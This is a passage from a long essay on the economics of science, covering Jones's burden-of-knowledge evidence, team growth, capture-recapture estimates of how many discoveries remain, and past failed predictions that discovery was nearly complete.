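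Researchers can also specialise. Jones models the trade-off as E = b × D, where E is training time, b is the breadth of a person's expertise and D is the distance to the frontier of knowledge. If the distance doubles, a chemist can train for twice as long, or train for the same time and learn about metal alloys but not organic compounds. A project that needs both then requires two chemists. The model therefore predicts that researchers will start later, know less outside their specialty and work in larger teams.

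Nobody can measure the distance to the frontier directly, but researchers can infer it from the equation D = E/b. If training lengthens from 6 to 8 years while breadth falls by a third, the distance has doubled. Longer training alone would be weaker evidence of a growing distance, since people might be learning more.

### Evidence from inventors and research teams

Jones tested the predictions with American patents. In a sample of 6,541 inventors, the average age at first patent was 31 and rose at a rate of 6.6 years per century. But the sample covers only 1985 to 1999, so the actual increase was less than a year.

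The evidence on specialisation comes from 2.1 million patents issued between 1975 and 1999. In 34 of 36 fields, inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Teams switched as often as before, which suggests that they provide breadth that individuals have lost. Fields with deeper knowledge also had larger teams and more specialised inventors at any given time. A cause that affected all inventors equally, such as cheaper communication, would not by itself produce these differences between fields.

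Jones also worked with Wuchty and Uzzi to examine about 20 million journal articles published since 1955. The average number of authors rose in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering and in all 54 fields of social science. Team sizes for papers and patents grew by roughly 15 to 20 percent per decade.

Larger teams aren't necessarily less productive, because they may produce better work. In science and engineering, papers by teams received an average of 12 citations, compared with 4.6 for papers by single authors. But a team of three or more received fewer citations per person than a single author. Patents by teams averaged 6.7 citations and those by single inventors 5.6, so even two inventors received fewer each than one working alone. These figures would overstate how much teamwork lowers productivity if team members divide their time among more projects than people working alone.

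### Why great discoveries come later in life

*Age and Great Invention* covers 544 Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, and 286 inventors listed in almanacs of technology. Over the 20th century, the average age at which they made their great achievements rose by 5 to 6 years. Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011) reports on a related study of the science prizes. Before 1905, about 20 percent of winners had done their prize-winning work before they were 30, but by 2000 almost none had.

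Some of this increase comes from an ageing population. If a country has more 50-year-old scientists than before, more great discoveries will come from 50-year-olds even if nobody works differently. Jones corrected for this with census data on Americans' ages. Among 294 American-born innovators, the estimated age at which they began their active careers rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000. The standard error is roughly 3 years, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer than 8 years. Output in middle age and later did not rise to compensate, and Jones estimates that an innovator's lifetime potential fell by 30 percent.

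Longer education explains part of the delay. The average age at which Nobel laureates received their highest degree, usually a doctorate, rose by about 4 years over the century. Postdoctoral jobs, in which scientists continue to train after the doctorate, may account for some of the rest.

Jones used the world wars to test whether training is necessary for discovery. Future laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a war began finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later. The First World War had little effect on the age of discovery, but only ten laureates were between degrees when it began. The results suggest that researchers can't skip training, but they don't show that the amount of training needed has increased.

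### When Soviet mathematics became available

The end of the Cold War tested more directly whether new knowledge leads to larger teams. The Soviet Union led the world in several branches of mathematics, but its government restricted travel and foreign publication, and few Western mathematicians read Russian. Around 1990, decades of Soviet results suddenly became available. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a colleague from the Soviet Union told him that Soviet scientists had already worked extensively on such problems.

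Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used 563,462 papers from 1970 to 2010, excluding any with a Soviet author, to compare subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong with subfields where they had been weak. In the three subfields where the Soviets had been strongest, including Fourier analysis, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before the Soviet Union collapsed to 1.78 afterwards. In the three where they had been weakest, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. The extra growth in the first group was about 8 percent.

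The gap between the groups had been stable for two decades before 1990. Mathematicians in the Soviet-dominated subfields also began to cite more Soviet work and to specialise more. The number of topics an author had published on in the past five years fell by 7 percent relative to the other group. For the same individuals over time, the relative decline was only 1 percent, so most of the change came from differences between earlier and later authors. This would be expected under the burden of knowledge if people choose their specialties mainly when they are young.

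Competition for jobs could also have encouraged teamwork. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Soviet emigration reduced the output of American mathematicians who worked on the same topics, and that more of them moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. Sharing projects would have reduced the risk of having nothing to publish. To test this explanation, Agrawal and colleagues examined Japanese journals, since few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. They found an effect of about 7 percent there too. This makes local competition an unlikely explanation, but mathematicians also compete internationally for jobs and space in journals.

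They estimate that the new knowledge accounts for about 24 percent of the growth in team size in the most affected subfields, or 8 of 33 percentage points. This could be too low, because knowledge was also accumulating in the subfields they used for comparison. It could also overstate the effect of gradual progress, which researchers may absorb more easily than many results arriving at once. The experiment measures how mathematicians organised their work, not how much each of them achieved.

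### The cost of changing fields

If expertise takes years to acquire, researchers who leave their specialty should do less successful work at first. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* found that research had less impact the further scientists moved from their earlier work. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but suggested other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned the analysis for using journals instead of fields. Another possible explanation is that scientists are more likely to change direction when their work is already going badly.

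A penalty for changing fields would make it harder for researchers to move elsewhere when their own field runs out of promising ideas. A neighbouring field could still have such ideas, but researchers would need years of new training to find them.

### Other reasons for later starts and larger teams

The need to share expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, could explain larger teams in some fields, but not in mathematics. Agrawal and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of mathematics papers written by teams rose from 19 to 57 percent over the second half of the 20th century. Cheaper communication and travel could have contributed, as could a growing willingness to list people as coauthors instead of thanking them in the acknowledgements. AI is too recent to explain the trend, and Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, found no detectable effect on team size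 through 2025.

Funding rules can delay careers even if young researchers already know enough. Young scientists have become less likely to win grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Jones thinks this partly reflects their longer training, but funders could also be lengthening that training if they prefer applicants with long records, because young scientists must then spend more years in other people's laboratories. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones considers whether people similarly extend their training to build the reputation needed for grants. He replies that economists also made their prize-winning discoveries later in life, although they had little need for large grants.

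Universities might also have lengthened degrees without teaching anything more that researchers need. The resulting delay would look like a burden of knowledge, but shorter degrees could remove it. Jones thinks teaching would have had to become much less efficient to explain an eight-year delay, and that better technology should have made it more efficient. Longer lives might also have led people to study for longer, since they would have more time to benefit from their education. But life expectancy rose for scientists in every field, so it can't explain why physicists briefly became younger at the time of their great discoveries while other scientists became older.

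### When new theories replace old knowledge

This exception in physics coincided with the quantum revolution of 1900 to 1927. Existing theory had failed, so young physicists had less to learn before they could work on the most important problems. Both the age at doctorate and the age at great achievement fell until the late 1920s, then rose again as physicists built on the new theory. Albert Einstein and Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, each made major contributions at 26.

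*Against the Burden of Knowledge* disputes that discovery is getting harder because researchers have more to learn. One reason to doubt this explanation is that a better theory can replace an older one, explaining more while taking less time to learn. Once astronomers accepted that planets follow ellipses around the sun, students no longer had to master the complicated system of circles previously used to predict planetary positions.

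Such compression has been too rare to stop the overall trend. Jones infers from the rising ages that scientific revolutions are rare and that most progress adds to existing knowledge. But new industries can also shorten the route to the frontier. In the internet boom of the 1990s, for example, an entrepreneur could sell books online without a doctorate. When Jones compares innovators within the same field and country of birth, the age of great achievement rises by about 8 years per century, instead of 5 to 6. Innovation has therefore shifted towards fields and countries where people succeed younger, which offsets part of the burden.

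### How much of the fall could the burden explain?

If innovators worked until 65 and were equally productive every year, starting at 31 instead of 23 would shorten their careers from 42 years to 34 and cut their lifetime output by a factor of 1.24. Jones estimates a larger loss of 30 percent, or a factor of 1.43, because he gives more weight to the productive early years.

Even these modest factors probably overstate the effect on measured research productivity. If people trained for eight more years and then achieved as much each year as before, the economy would have fewer researchers, but each would be just as productive. Measured research productivity falls only if research budgets also pay for people still learning, such as doctoral students, or if researchers lose their best years.

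Specialisation could have a larger effect. If teams grew by 20 percent per decade from 1955 to 2005, they became about 2.5 times as large, and at worst each discovery required 2.5 times as much labour. The table compares these estimates with the 41-fold fall in research productivity in the US economy since the 1930s.

| Assumption | Fall explained | Fall left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training leaves annual output unchanged | none | 41-fold |
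| Eight lost years reduce output in proportion | 1.24-fold | 33-fold |
| Output falls by Jones's 30 percent | 1.43-fold | 29-fold |
| The 30 percent loss, plus a quarter of team growth as lost output | 1.8-fold | 23-fold |
| The 30 percent loss, plus all team growth as lost output | 3.6-fold | 12-fold |

If teams had grown equally fast since the 1930s, the last assumption would still leave a fall of about 7-fold. That assumption is very pessimistic, because it treats every additional team member as contributing nothing.

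Jones attributes nearly half of the fall in individual research productivity over the 20th century to shorter careers, but he measures absolute gains. He calculates that the economy's productivity became 6 times as high while the number of researchers grew 19-fold, so each researcher's absolute contribution fell to about a third. In proportional terms, research productivity fell 19-fold, because growth stayed the same despite the increase in researchers. A 30 percent loss from shorter careers would still leave about a 13-fold fall unexplained.

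Longer training may also drive talented people away from research. Jones calculates that if people discount future rewards by 10 percent a year, a delay of 6 to 8 years cuts the value of a scientific career by 45 to 55 percent. Growing markets offset much of this loss for commercial inventors. He estimates that each year population growth raises the value of a patent by 1.5 percent, while larger teams and longer training reduce each inventor's reward by 1.9 percent. Basic researchers don't benefit from growing markets in the same way. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of the fall in researchers' average ability would already include any resulting loss of talent, so counting it separately would exaggerate the total.

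The burden also grows too slowly to explain the fastest declines. The starting age rises by 8 years per century, whereas research productivity in listed Chinese firms was halving about every three years.

### The burden and the number of remaining ideas

In *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, Jason Crawford treats the burden of knowledge as a separate cause from fishing out. He pictures the frontier of knowledge as the surface of an expanding sphere, where each researcher can push out only a fixed area. Doubling the radius quadruples the surface area, so advancing the frontier at the same speed takes four times as many researchers, even if no problem has become harder.

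If technology, A, is the radius of the sphere, each researcher's proportional contribution falls to an eighth when A doubles, which corresponds to a β of 3. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy is slightly above 3, but the match means little because β is only 1 if A is the volume instead of the radius.

Researchers would need the same training and the same number of colleagues whether knowledge could expand forever or was about to reach a limit. The burden depends on how much people must learn and how quickly they can learn it, so it is compatible with any number of remaining ideas. Faster learning would lighten it without increasing the number of ideas left to find.

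## Can data distinguish a finite stock from rising search costs?

Output per researcher falls if a field is running out of discoveries, but it also falls if each new discovery takes more effort to find. Suppose a closed field contains 1,000 discoveries, all equally hard to find. An open field contains an unlimited number, but each takes 0.1 percent more effort than the one before. After 100 discoveries, output per researcher has fallen to 90 percent of its original level in the closed field and 90.5 percent in the open one. After 500 discoveries, the figures are 50 and 61 percent. With noisy data, nobody could tell the fields apart until perhaps half of the closed field's discoveries had been made. If the effort per discovery in the open field rose a little faster, its decline could match the closed field's exactly up to that point.

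Separating the two hypotheses therefore takes some evidence besides the decline itself. The table lists four observations on which they differ.

| Observation | A finite stock is running out | The stock is large but search costs are rising |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing-returns parameter (β) | rises over time, fastest near the ceiling | need not change |
| A new instrument or kind of searcher arrives | short burst of discoveries | lasting flow of discoveries |
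| Independent searchers compare their finds | many in common | few in common |
| Effort keeps accumulating | total approaches a fixed number | total keeps rising, perhaps slowly |

### Does β rise over time?

If there is a ceiling, the measured β rises as technology approaches it. Bloom and colleagues publish one β for each technology, not one for each period, but their figures for the US economy allow a rough check. Between two dates, β is the log of the factor by which research productivity fell, divided by the log of the factor by which technology rose.

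Research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, so it must have fallen 4.7-fold between the 1960s and the 1980s. On Philippon's linear trend, TFP rose by about a third in the earlier interval and about a quarter in the later one. That gives a β of about 5.4 for the earlier interval and 2.4 for the later one, whereas a nearby ceiling would cause β to rise.

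This result is fragile. If true TFP growth in the 2000s was 30 percent lower than the measured rate, research productivity fell 2.4-fold after the 1980s instead of 1.7-fold, and the later β rises to about 4. TFP also changes for reasons largely unrelated to research. Erdil and colleagues point out that it fell in the United States between 1976 and 1983, although the country presumably did not lose any technology. Averaging by decade smooths out such episodes but leaves only eight data points since the 1930s. Even the decade averages imply a negative β between the 1980s and the 1990s, when research productivity rose slightly.

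Decade averages could reveal a ceiling only if it were very close. In the simplest bounded equation, growth slows in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling. Under that equation, β would have risen since the 1960s by only about 0.6 if TFP had reached half of its ceiling by the 2000s, by 2.2 if it had reached three quarters, and by nearly 8 if it had reached nine tenths. The standard error of Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the whole period is 2.5, so either of the first two increases could easily go unnoticed. The economy-wide data are therefore some evidence against a ceiling just above the present level, but almost none about one at least twice as high.

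The transistor series can't provide this test either. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate for it, so their data can't show any slowdown near the end. The processor performance figures in *Eroom's law strikes again* do include the slowdown after 2003. If research effort grew by about 7 percent every year, β rose from roughly 0.3 to 1.3.

Of the series examined here, processor performance comes closest to the pattern expected from a ceiling. But manufacturers were also switching to multi-core chips in those years, so some of their research may have gone into improvements that the measure captures poorly. β can also rise for reasons other than a ceiling. For example, research on cures for cancer became less productive after the mid-1980s, but that does not by itself show that cures were running out.

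### What happens when a new instrument arrives?

The discovery rate after a new instrument arrives can show how many discoveries were left to make. Suppose researchers in two fields each make one discovery a year, but one field has 100 discoveries left and the other has 10,000. An instrument then makes every remaining discovery ten times as easy to find. Both fields jump to ten discoveries a year. In the small field, the rate falls to about five a year after 7 years and one a year after 22. In the large field, the rate is still 9.8 a year after 22 years.

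A nearly empty field and a large one that is getting harder to search look the same at first, so telling them apart takes time. A lasting flow of discoveries from an instrument is more informative than a short burst. A burst that ends quickly could mean that the field is nearly empty, or that researchers have found the instrument's easy targets and reached its limits, which can happen even in a large field.

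According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?*, astronomers found unsuspected phenomena whenever they gained access to a new range of radiation, such as radio waves or X-rays. No one could have predicted most of these phenomena from optical telescopes, however carefully they analysed the falling returns to building larger ones.

A more recent case is the gravitational-wave detector, which measures the tiny stretching of space as a wave passes. In *Astronomy's upper bounds*, a review of Martin Harwit's latest book, Moran (2022) recalls that Harwit recommended in 1981 that fellow astronomers look into the cost and feasibility of such instruments. The first detection came in 2015, from two merging black holes, and by 2020 the detectors had recorded about 90 mergers.

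Whether this was a lasting flow depends on whether one counts events or kinds of phenomena. The number of mergers is enormous, and better detectors keep finding more of them. But nearly all of the 90 were pairs of black holes, so the detectors added far fewer new kinds of phenomena than new events. A field can have a practically endless supply of instances but few kinds, so research productivity could stay high for someone cataloguing mergers while falling steeply for someone looking for a new type of object.

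New instruments also make it risky to infer a ceiling from a flattened curve. *Big and Small* (2010) describes the views of Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the measurement of science. Price noted that when a field's exponential growth reaches a ceiling, the field may die out, or a reorganisation or change in technology may start a new period of exponential growth. Before the new technology arrives, the two cases can look identical. The same caution applies to new kinds of searcher, most recently AI systems in mathematics.

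Harwit argues that the universe blocks many of the signals that astronomers might use, which limits what their instruments can detect. Gas between the stars stops radio waves longer than about 10 kilometres, and the faint microwave radiation that fills space destroys the most energetic gamma rays. Phenomena detectable only through blocked signals would stay undiscovered, so the number that astronomers can find may be smaller than the number that exist.

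### How much do independent searchers overlap?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If few fish in the second catch are marked, the population must be large. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate a stock of discoveries before it is exhausted.

Suppose one group finds n₁ items, another finds n₂, and m items appear on both lists. If the groups search independently and all items are equally easy to find, the share of the second group's items that the first group also found, m/n₂, should be about the share of the whole stock that the first group found, n₁/N. Rearranging gives

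N = n₁n₂/m

If two groups each find 100 items and 50 of them are the same, the estimated stock is 200. If only 5 are the same, the estimate is 2,000. The estimate doesn't use information about how hard the items were to find, so it can distinguish a finite stock from items becoming harder to find, which a curve of falling output can't do.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied a version of this method to 1,368 ideas for products and businesses. Students had produced the ideas for five separate assignments, mostly without seeing each other's suggestions. Other students then read lists of the ideas and marked any that were essentially identical. In their model, if there are T possible ideas and each is equally likely to occur to someone, the expected number of different ideas among n suggestions is

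u = T × (1 − e^(−n/T))

For the narrowest assignment, new technology for university classrooms, 271 of the students' 311 suggestions were distinct. That implies a total of about 1,100 possible ideas, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 806 to 1,493. For web-based products, 238 of 249 suggestions were distinct, which implies a total of about 2,700 possible ideas.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich treated two ideas as identical if at least 70 percent of the raters who saw both said so. When they lowered the threshold to 50 percent, the number of different classroom ideas dropped from 271 to 216. With that number, the same formula gives a total of about 400 instead of 1,100. The estimate is also finite partly because the method groups similar ideas together. If every small variation counted as a new idea, the number of ideas would be unlimited.

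Some ideas are also more obvious than others. Independent searchers tend to find the obvious ones, so their ideas overlap more than they would if all ideas were equally easy to find, and the estimate of the stock comes out too low. When Kornish and Ulrich corrected for this using the frequencies they had observed, all five estimates rose by 4 to 10 percent. That correction could still be too small, since it cannot include ideas so obscure that no student had them.

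#### Why shared training biases the estimate

Searchers with the same training tend to look in the same places. Suppose 2,000 discoveries are possible and two groups find 100 each. If they search independently, they should have about 5 in common. But if their training led both groups to search among the same 400, they will have about 25 in common, and the formula will give a stock of 400. That is the correct size of the part they searched, but it leaves out the other 1,600 discoveries.

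Kornish and Ulrich make a similar point with surgical instruments, for which schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would each suggest a different range of ideas. Their totals estimate only how many ideas an unlimited number of people like those they studied would produce. The same limitation applies to estimating a ceiling from the work of human researchers, because a large overlap in that work could mean that few discoveries remain or that scientists with similar education have been working on similar problems.

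#### Multiple discoveries in science

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently, and the sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries multiples. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cites a list of some 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. He thought such cases suggest that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people pay attention to the problem.

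Even if Merton was right that discoveries are inevitable, this concerns when they happen, not how many remain. His explanation also conflicts with the capture-recapture assumption that searchers work independently. Merton argued that scientists who work far apart still respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. If so, they will make the same discoveries more often than independent searchers would, and an estimate of the total stock based on their overlap will be too low.

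A list of multiples is not enough to use the formula N = n₁n₂/m, because it gives the number of shared discoveries but not the total each group of scientists made. Price suggested a way around this. Suppose scientists find the available discoveries at random, with an average of one finder per discovery. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur, 37 percent of the discoveries will have no finder, 37 percent will have one, 18 percent will have two and 6 percent will have three. For any average, the number of discoveries with three finders divided by the number with two equals a third of that average. The multiples alone are therefore enough to estimate the average, and from it the share of available discoveries that everyone missed.

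In *Abstracts 1-199*, summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that this model reproduces almost all of the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that many possible discoveries fail to happen, so scientific progress is less inevitable than the multiples seem to imply. In a later analysis of 579 multiples, chance explained them better than the spirit of the times or individual genius.

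Simonton also warned that the lists may omit many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If they omit cases with two discoverers more often than cases with three, the average number of discoverers will appear too high, and the model will underestimate how many discoveries everyone missed. This adds to the bias from shared training, which also makes the stock look smaller than it is.

More recent data suggest that overlap is rare. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study by Painter and coauthors in which 5.6 percent of a set of new scientific keywords appeared in more than one paper in the year they were introduced. Some of the papers sharing a keyword also shared an author, so Clancy considers 2 to 3 percent a more plausible rate of independent discovery. In the Poisson model, a rate of 2.5 percent means that each available idea has an average of about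 0.05 finders a year, so researchers would find only about one in 20 of the ideas within reach in that time.

That figure may be too optimistic. Scientists often drop a project when they learn that someone else has finished it, and a paper that comes second may never be published. Both hide overlap and make the stock of ideas look larger. The calculation also covers only ideas within reach at one time. A field could have 20 times as many available ideas as it uses this year and still reach a limit later, or it could keep gaining new ones as fast as researchers use them.

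#### Counting the phenomena in the sky

Harwit estimated how many kinds of astronomical phenomena exist by treating different types of signal, such as visible light and X-rays, as separate searches and comparing how much their findings overlap. The magazine Astronomy (2005) quotes his comparison with collecting baseball cards. Almost every card is new at the start of a season, but duplicates become more common as the collection grows, and their frequency indicates the size of the full set.

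In 1981, Harwit listed 43 major astronomical phenomena and estimated that there were about 100 in total. Moran reports that forty years later the list had grown to 60 and Harwit still estimated a total of about 100. This is a better test than fitting a curve once, because the estimate could easily have grown along with the list. But Harwit decided what counted as a distinct phenomenon both times, and if he had split the categories more finely, both numbers would have been higher. He also expects the remaining discoveries to take several centuries, so even if the stock is finite and totals 100, astronomers would not soon run out of phenomena to discover.

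### What do fields with a finite stock look like?

Some fields certainly have a finite number of things to find, so we can check whether exhaustion leaves a recognisable pattern in the data. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (Arbesman, 2009) studied mammal species, minor planets (mostly asteroids) and chemical elements. The number of mammal species must be finite, as must the number of minor planets above any given size. The number of elements is probably finite too, because very heavy nuclei fall apart almost at once, though nobody knows the exact limit.

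Arbesman used size as a stand-in for ease of discovery. Large mammals and asteroids are easier to notice than small ones, while heavier elements tend to be rarer and less stable. He averaged the size of each year's discoveries and fitted an exponential decline.

| Field | Measure of ease | Decline per year | Half-life in years | Variation explained by the curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets, 1802–2008 | average diameter | 2.5% | 28 | 93% |
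| Mammal species, 1760–2003 | average body mass | 2.6% | 27 | 31% |
| Chemical elements, 1669–2006 | inverse of atomic weight | 0.75% | 93 | 35% |

Discovery became harder in all three fields, but it did not slow down. Zoologists kept describing about 250 new mammal species a decade, and chemists and physicists kept adding about four elements a decade. The number of known minor planets grew almost exponentially, although the ease of discovery fell more regularly there than in the other two fields. Increasing effort and better instruments made up for the growing difficulty. A finite stock can therefore support steady or accelerating discovery for centuries, so steady economic growth is poor evidence that technology has no ceiling.

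The decline in ease doesn't show how much remains either. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so it can predict the average size of the asteroids astronomers will find in 2050 but not when they will find the last one. There are also far more small asteroids than large ones, so the stock grows each time astronomers lower the minimum size they count. Arbesman acknowledges that the result for mammals may simply reflect that most mammals are small.

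Arbesman also proposed a model in which the rate of discovery equals scientific effort, which follows an S-shaped curve, multiplied by ease of discovery, which declines exponentially. The model closely fits the history of mammal discoveries, but this is weak support for the mechanism because he defines the model's output as discoveries per year and then fits it to the total number of species known.

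*A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) describes how a finite stock runs out. Each search turns up one item at random, which counts as a discovery only if the searcher does not already know it. With 100 equally likely items, it takes about 69 searches to find half of them, 229 to find 90 percent and 458 to find 99 percent. The chance that a search yields a discovery falls in proportion to the number of items left to find.

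Vempaty and colleagues link this model to the S-shaped curves that researchers have observed in several fields, but the model explains only the upper half of an S because, with one search per period, discoveries never accelerate. The early acceleration must come from growing effort or better instruments, and its size does not indicate how large the stock is. The upper half can identify a limit only after the search has used up much of the stock. In anatomy, for example, the search for major human organs ended when Ivar Sandström described the parathyroid glands in 1880. Anatomists could be confident that the search was over because they could examine the whole body, but nobody can examine the whole range of possible technologies.

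### US oil and the meaning of a stock

American oil production shows that a finite-stock model can fit the data well for decades and still give the wrong limit. In 1956, the Shell geologist M. King Hubbert assumed that the United States would produce 150 to 200 billion barrels in total. If production followed a bell-shaped curve, it would then peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008.

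A later version of Hubbert's method estimates the total recoverable stock from production data alone. It divides each year's production by cumulative production to date and plots the result against cumulative production. For example, if annual production is 3 percent of cumulative production when the country has produced 100 billion barrels, and 1.5 percent when it has produced 150 billion, a straight line through the two points reaches zero at 200 billion, the estimated total. This line is the simplest bounded growth equation with β equal to zero, constant effort, and cumulative production in place of technology. American data stayed close to such a line for several decades.

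Then oil companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock and release the oil. Production rose again after 2008, passed the 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Cumulative production passed Hubbert's upper figure of 200 billion barrels.

Until then, shale oil had almost no effect on the production figures, so no statistical analysis of them could have revealed it. The amount of oil in the ground was finite throughout, but the straight line had estimated the amount companies could recover with the methods they were using, and that amount grew when the methods changed.

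## How have earlier claims that discovery was nearly complete fared?

The limit Hubbert predicted for American oil production failed when drilling methods changed. People have been announcing limits to science and technology as a whole since at least the 1890s, and enough time has passed to check most of these claims. The claims based on slowing progress matter most here, because they rest on the same inference as the argument that today's falling research productivity is a sign of a ceiling.

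### When theories looked complete

The best-known claim comes from *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an 1894 address at the University of Chicago by the American physicist Albert Michelson. He thought it probable that physicists had already established most of the "grand underlying principles" and would make further advances mainly by applying them rigorously. He also cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" who expected future truths "in the sixth place of decimals". But he began by warning that it is never safe to say that physics has no more marvels in store.

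Michelson had become more confident by 1903, when he wrote in *Light Waves and Their Uses* that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws and that new findings were extremely unlikely to supplant them. By then, physicists had found X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and Max Planck had introduced the quantum. Einstein published special relativity in 1905.

Michelson's evidence was a list of discoveries that began with small discrepancies. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus strayed slightly from its predicted path, and Lord Rayleigh found argon through tiny anomalies in the weight of nitrogen. Michelson was right that precise measurement would lead to discoveries, since Planck's work grew out of careful measurements of the radiation from hot bodies. But he wrongly expected such discrepancies to add new laws without overturning old ones.

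Michelson was speaking at the dedication of a laboratory, and in a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) a colleague recalls that the speech emphasised the value of refined measurement for progress. His error is a reason to distrust theories that look complete, but it doesn't test the inference from falling research productivity, because he did not argue that physics had slowed down.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent made a similar argument in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Biologists had worked out the structure of DNA and the genetic code, and Stent thought that only a few great problems remained, such as the origin of life and the workings of the brain. Within a decade, biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and to read its sequence, and had found that many genes come in separate pieces. The genetic code still held, so Stent was right about the basics,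 but he badly underestimated what people could still discover and do with them.

In *The End of Science* (1996), the journalist John Horgan argued that scientists had already made the great discoveries and would mostly fill in gaps. *Below the Surface* replies that some fields may be mature, but that biology, astronomy and several others have since made fundamental advances. The record is mixed. In 1998 astronomers unexpectedly found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. But gravitational waves and the Higgs boson, two of the most celebrated discoveries since then, confirmed predictions from 1916 and 1964, which roughly fits Horgan's view.

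### When counts of inventions fell

Merton (1935), in *Fluctuations in the Rate of Industrial Invention*, suspected that technological advance was slackening because American patenting had barely kept pace with population since 1885. In 1952 Alfred Stafford reported that patenting had declined in two thirds of all patent classes between 1916 and 1947, and he worried about diminishing returns. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, calls Stafford's article a "marvelous example" of how easily people make wrong predictions.

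Productivity did not fall along with patents. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, calculated that US TFP grew by 2.27 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, with advances in petrochemicals, aircraft, electrical machinery and other fields. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, made a larger allowance for workers' improving education and lowered the figure to 1.86 percent. They found that growth was faster after the war, at 1.98 percent a year from 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent from 1960 to 1973. On either estimate, technology was advancing quickly while Merton worried, and on the 2017 estimate it sped up after Stafford's warning.

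Patents had fallen partly for reasons unrelated to what remained to be discovered. Griliches reviews several, including courts that became hostile to corporate patents in the late 1930s, delays at the Patent Office, and rising wages, which made applying more expensive. He doubts that these fully explain why patents failed to keep up with research spending after the war.

Patenting in one class can also decline because inventors have moved to another, even if they haven't run out of ideas. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, found that railway patents rose and fell with railway investment and share prices for about a century. All three began a long decline around 1910, when road transport started to offer investors and inventors better returns.

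Returns to effort may still have fallen. A report for the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress estimated that inventive output had risen 105-fold since 1880 and inventive effort 345-fold, so each unit of effort produced about a third as much as in 1880. Merton and Stafford could therefore have been right to suspect diminishing returns but wrong to fear that invention was slowing.

In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), the economist Alvin Hansen worried that no great new industry had followed the railway and the car. He argued that investment had depended on new territory, population growth and invention, and that only invention remained, because settlers had already taken the important land and population growth was ending. Hansen expected chronic unemployment unless technology advanced faster or governments spent more, but he saw no basis for assuming that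 new industries were "a thing of the past". The economic historian O'Rourke therefore distinguishes this kind of stagnation, which comes from weak demand, from a slowdown in technology.

Hansen's forecast failed mainly because other conditions changed. Conversable Economist's *Secular stagnation back to Alvin Hansen* (2013) notes that he did not foresee the baby boom, which began less than a decade later. Storm, in *The Secular Stagnation of Productivity Growth*, writes that research spending rose sharply after the war, partly for military reasons, and spurred decades of technological progress.

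The most explicit estimate of a ceiling came much later, in Huebner's *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). Using a list of 7,198 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages, Huebner divided the number of events in each year by world population and fitted a curve, which peaked in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit, meaning the limit of what is worth developing, and would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038.

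These percentages depend on the shape of the curve. Huebner fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth. The area under such a curve is finite, so his method would always produce a limit. The only alternative he considered was exponential growth, so he left out the possibility that progress slows but never ends. By his own account, the 20th century had more innovations than the 19th, and the rate per person fell because population grew faster than the number of innovations.

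Huebner also showed that American patents per person had peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) pointed out that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. By 2019, US residents were receiving about 500 patents per million people a year, compared with fewer than 400 at the 1916 peak. A rise in patents does not necessarily mean more invention, but for the same reason the earlier fall was poor evidence of a ceiling. Huebner acknowledged that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and suggested that artificial intelligence could help overcome it.

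### Gordon against Mokyr

The economist Robert Gordon predicts lasting slow growth, not an end to discovery. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, summarise his view as being that the innovations surrounding industrialisation brought benefits that no later ones will match. Bakker and colleagues report Gordon's estimates that US total factor productivity grew by 0.46 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014.

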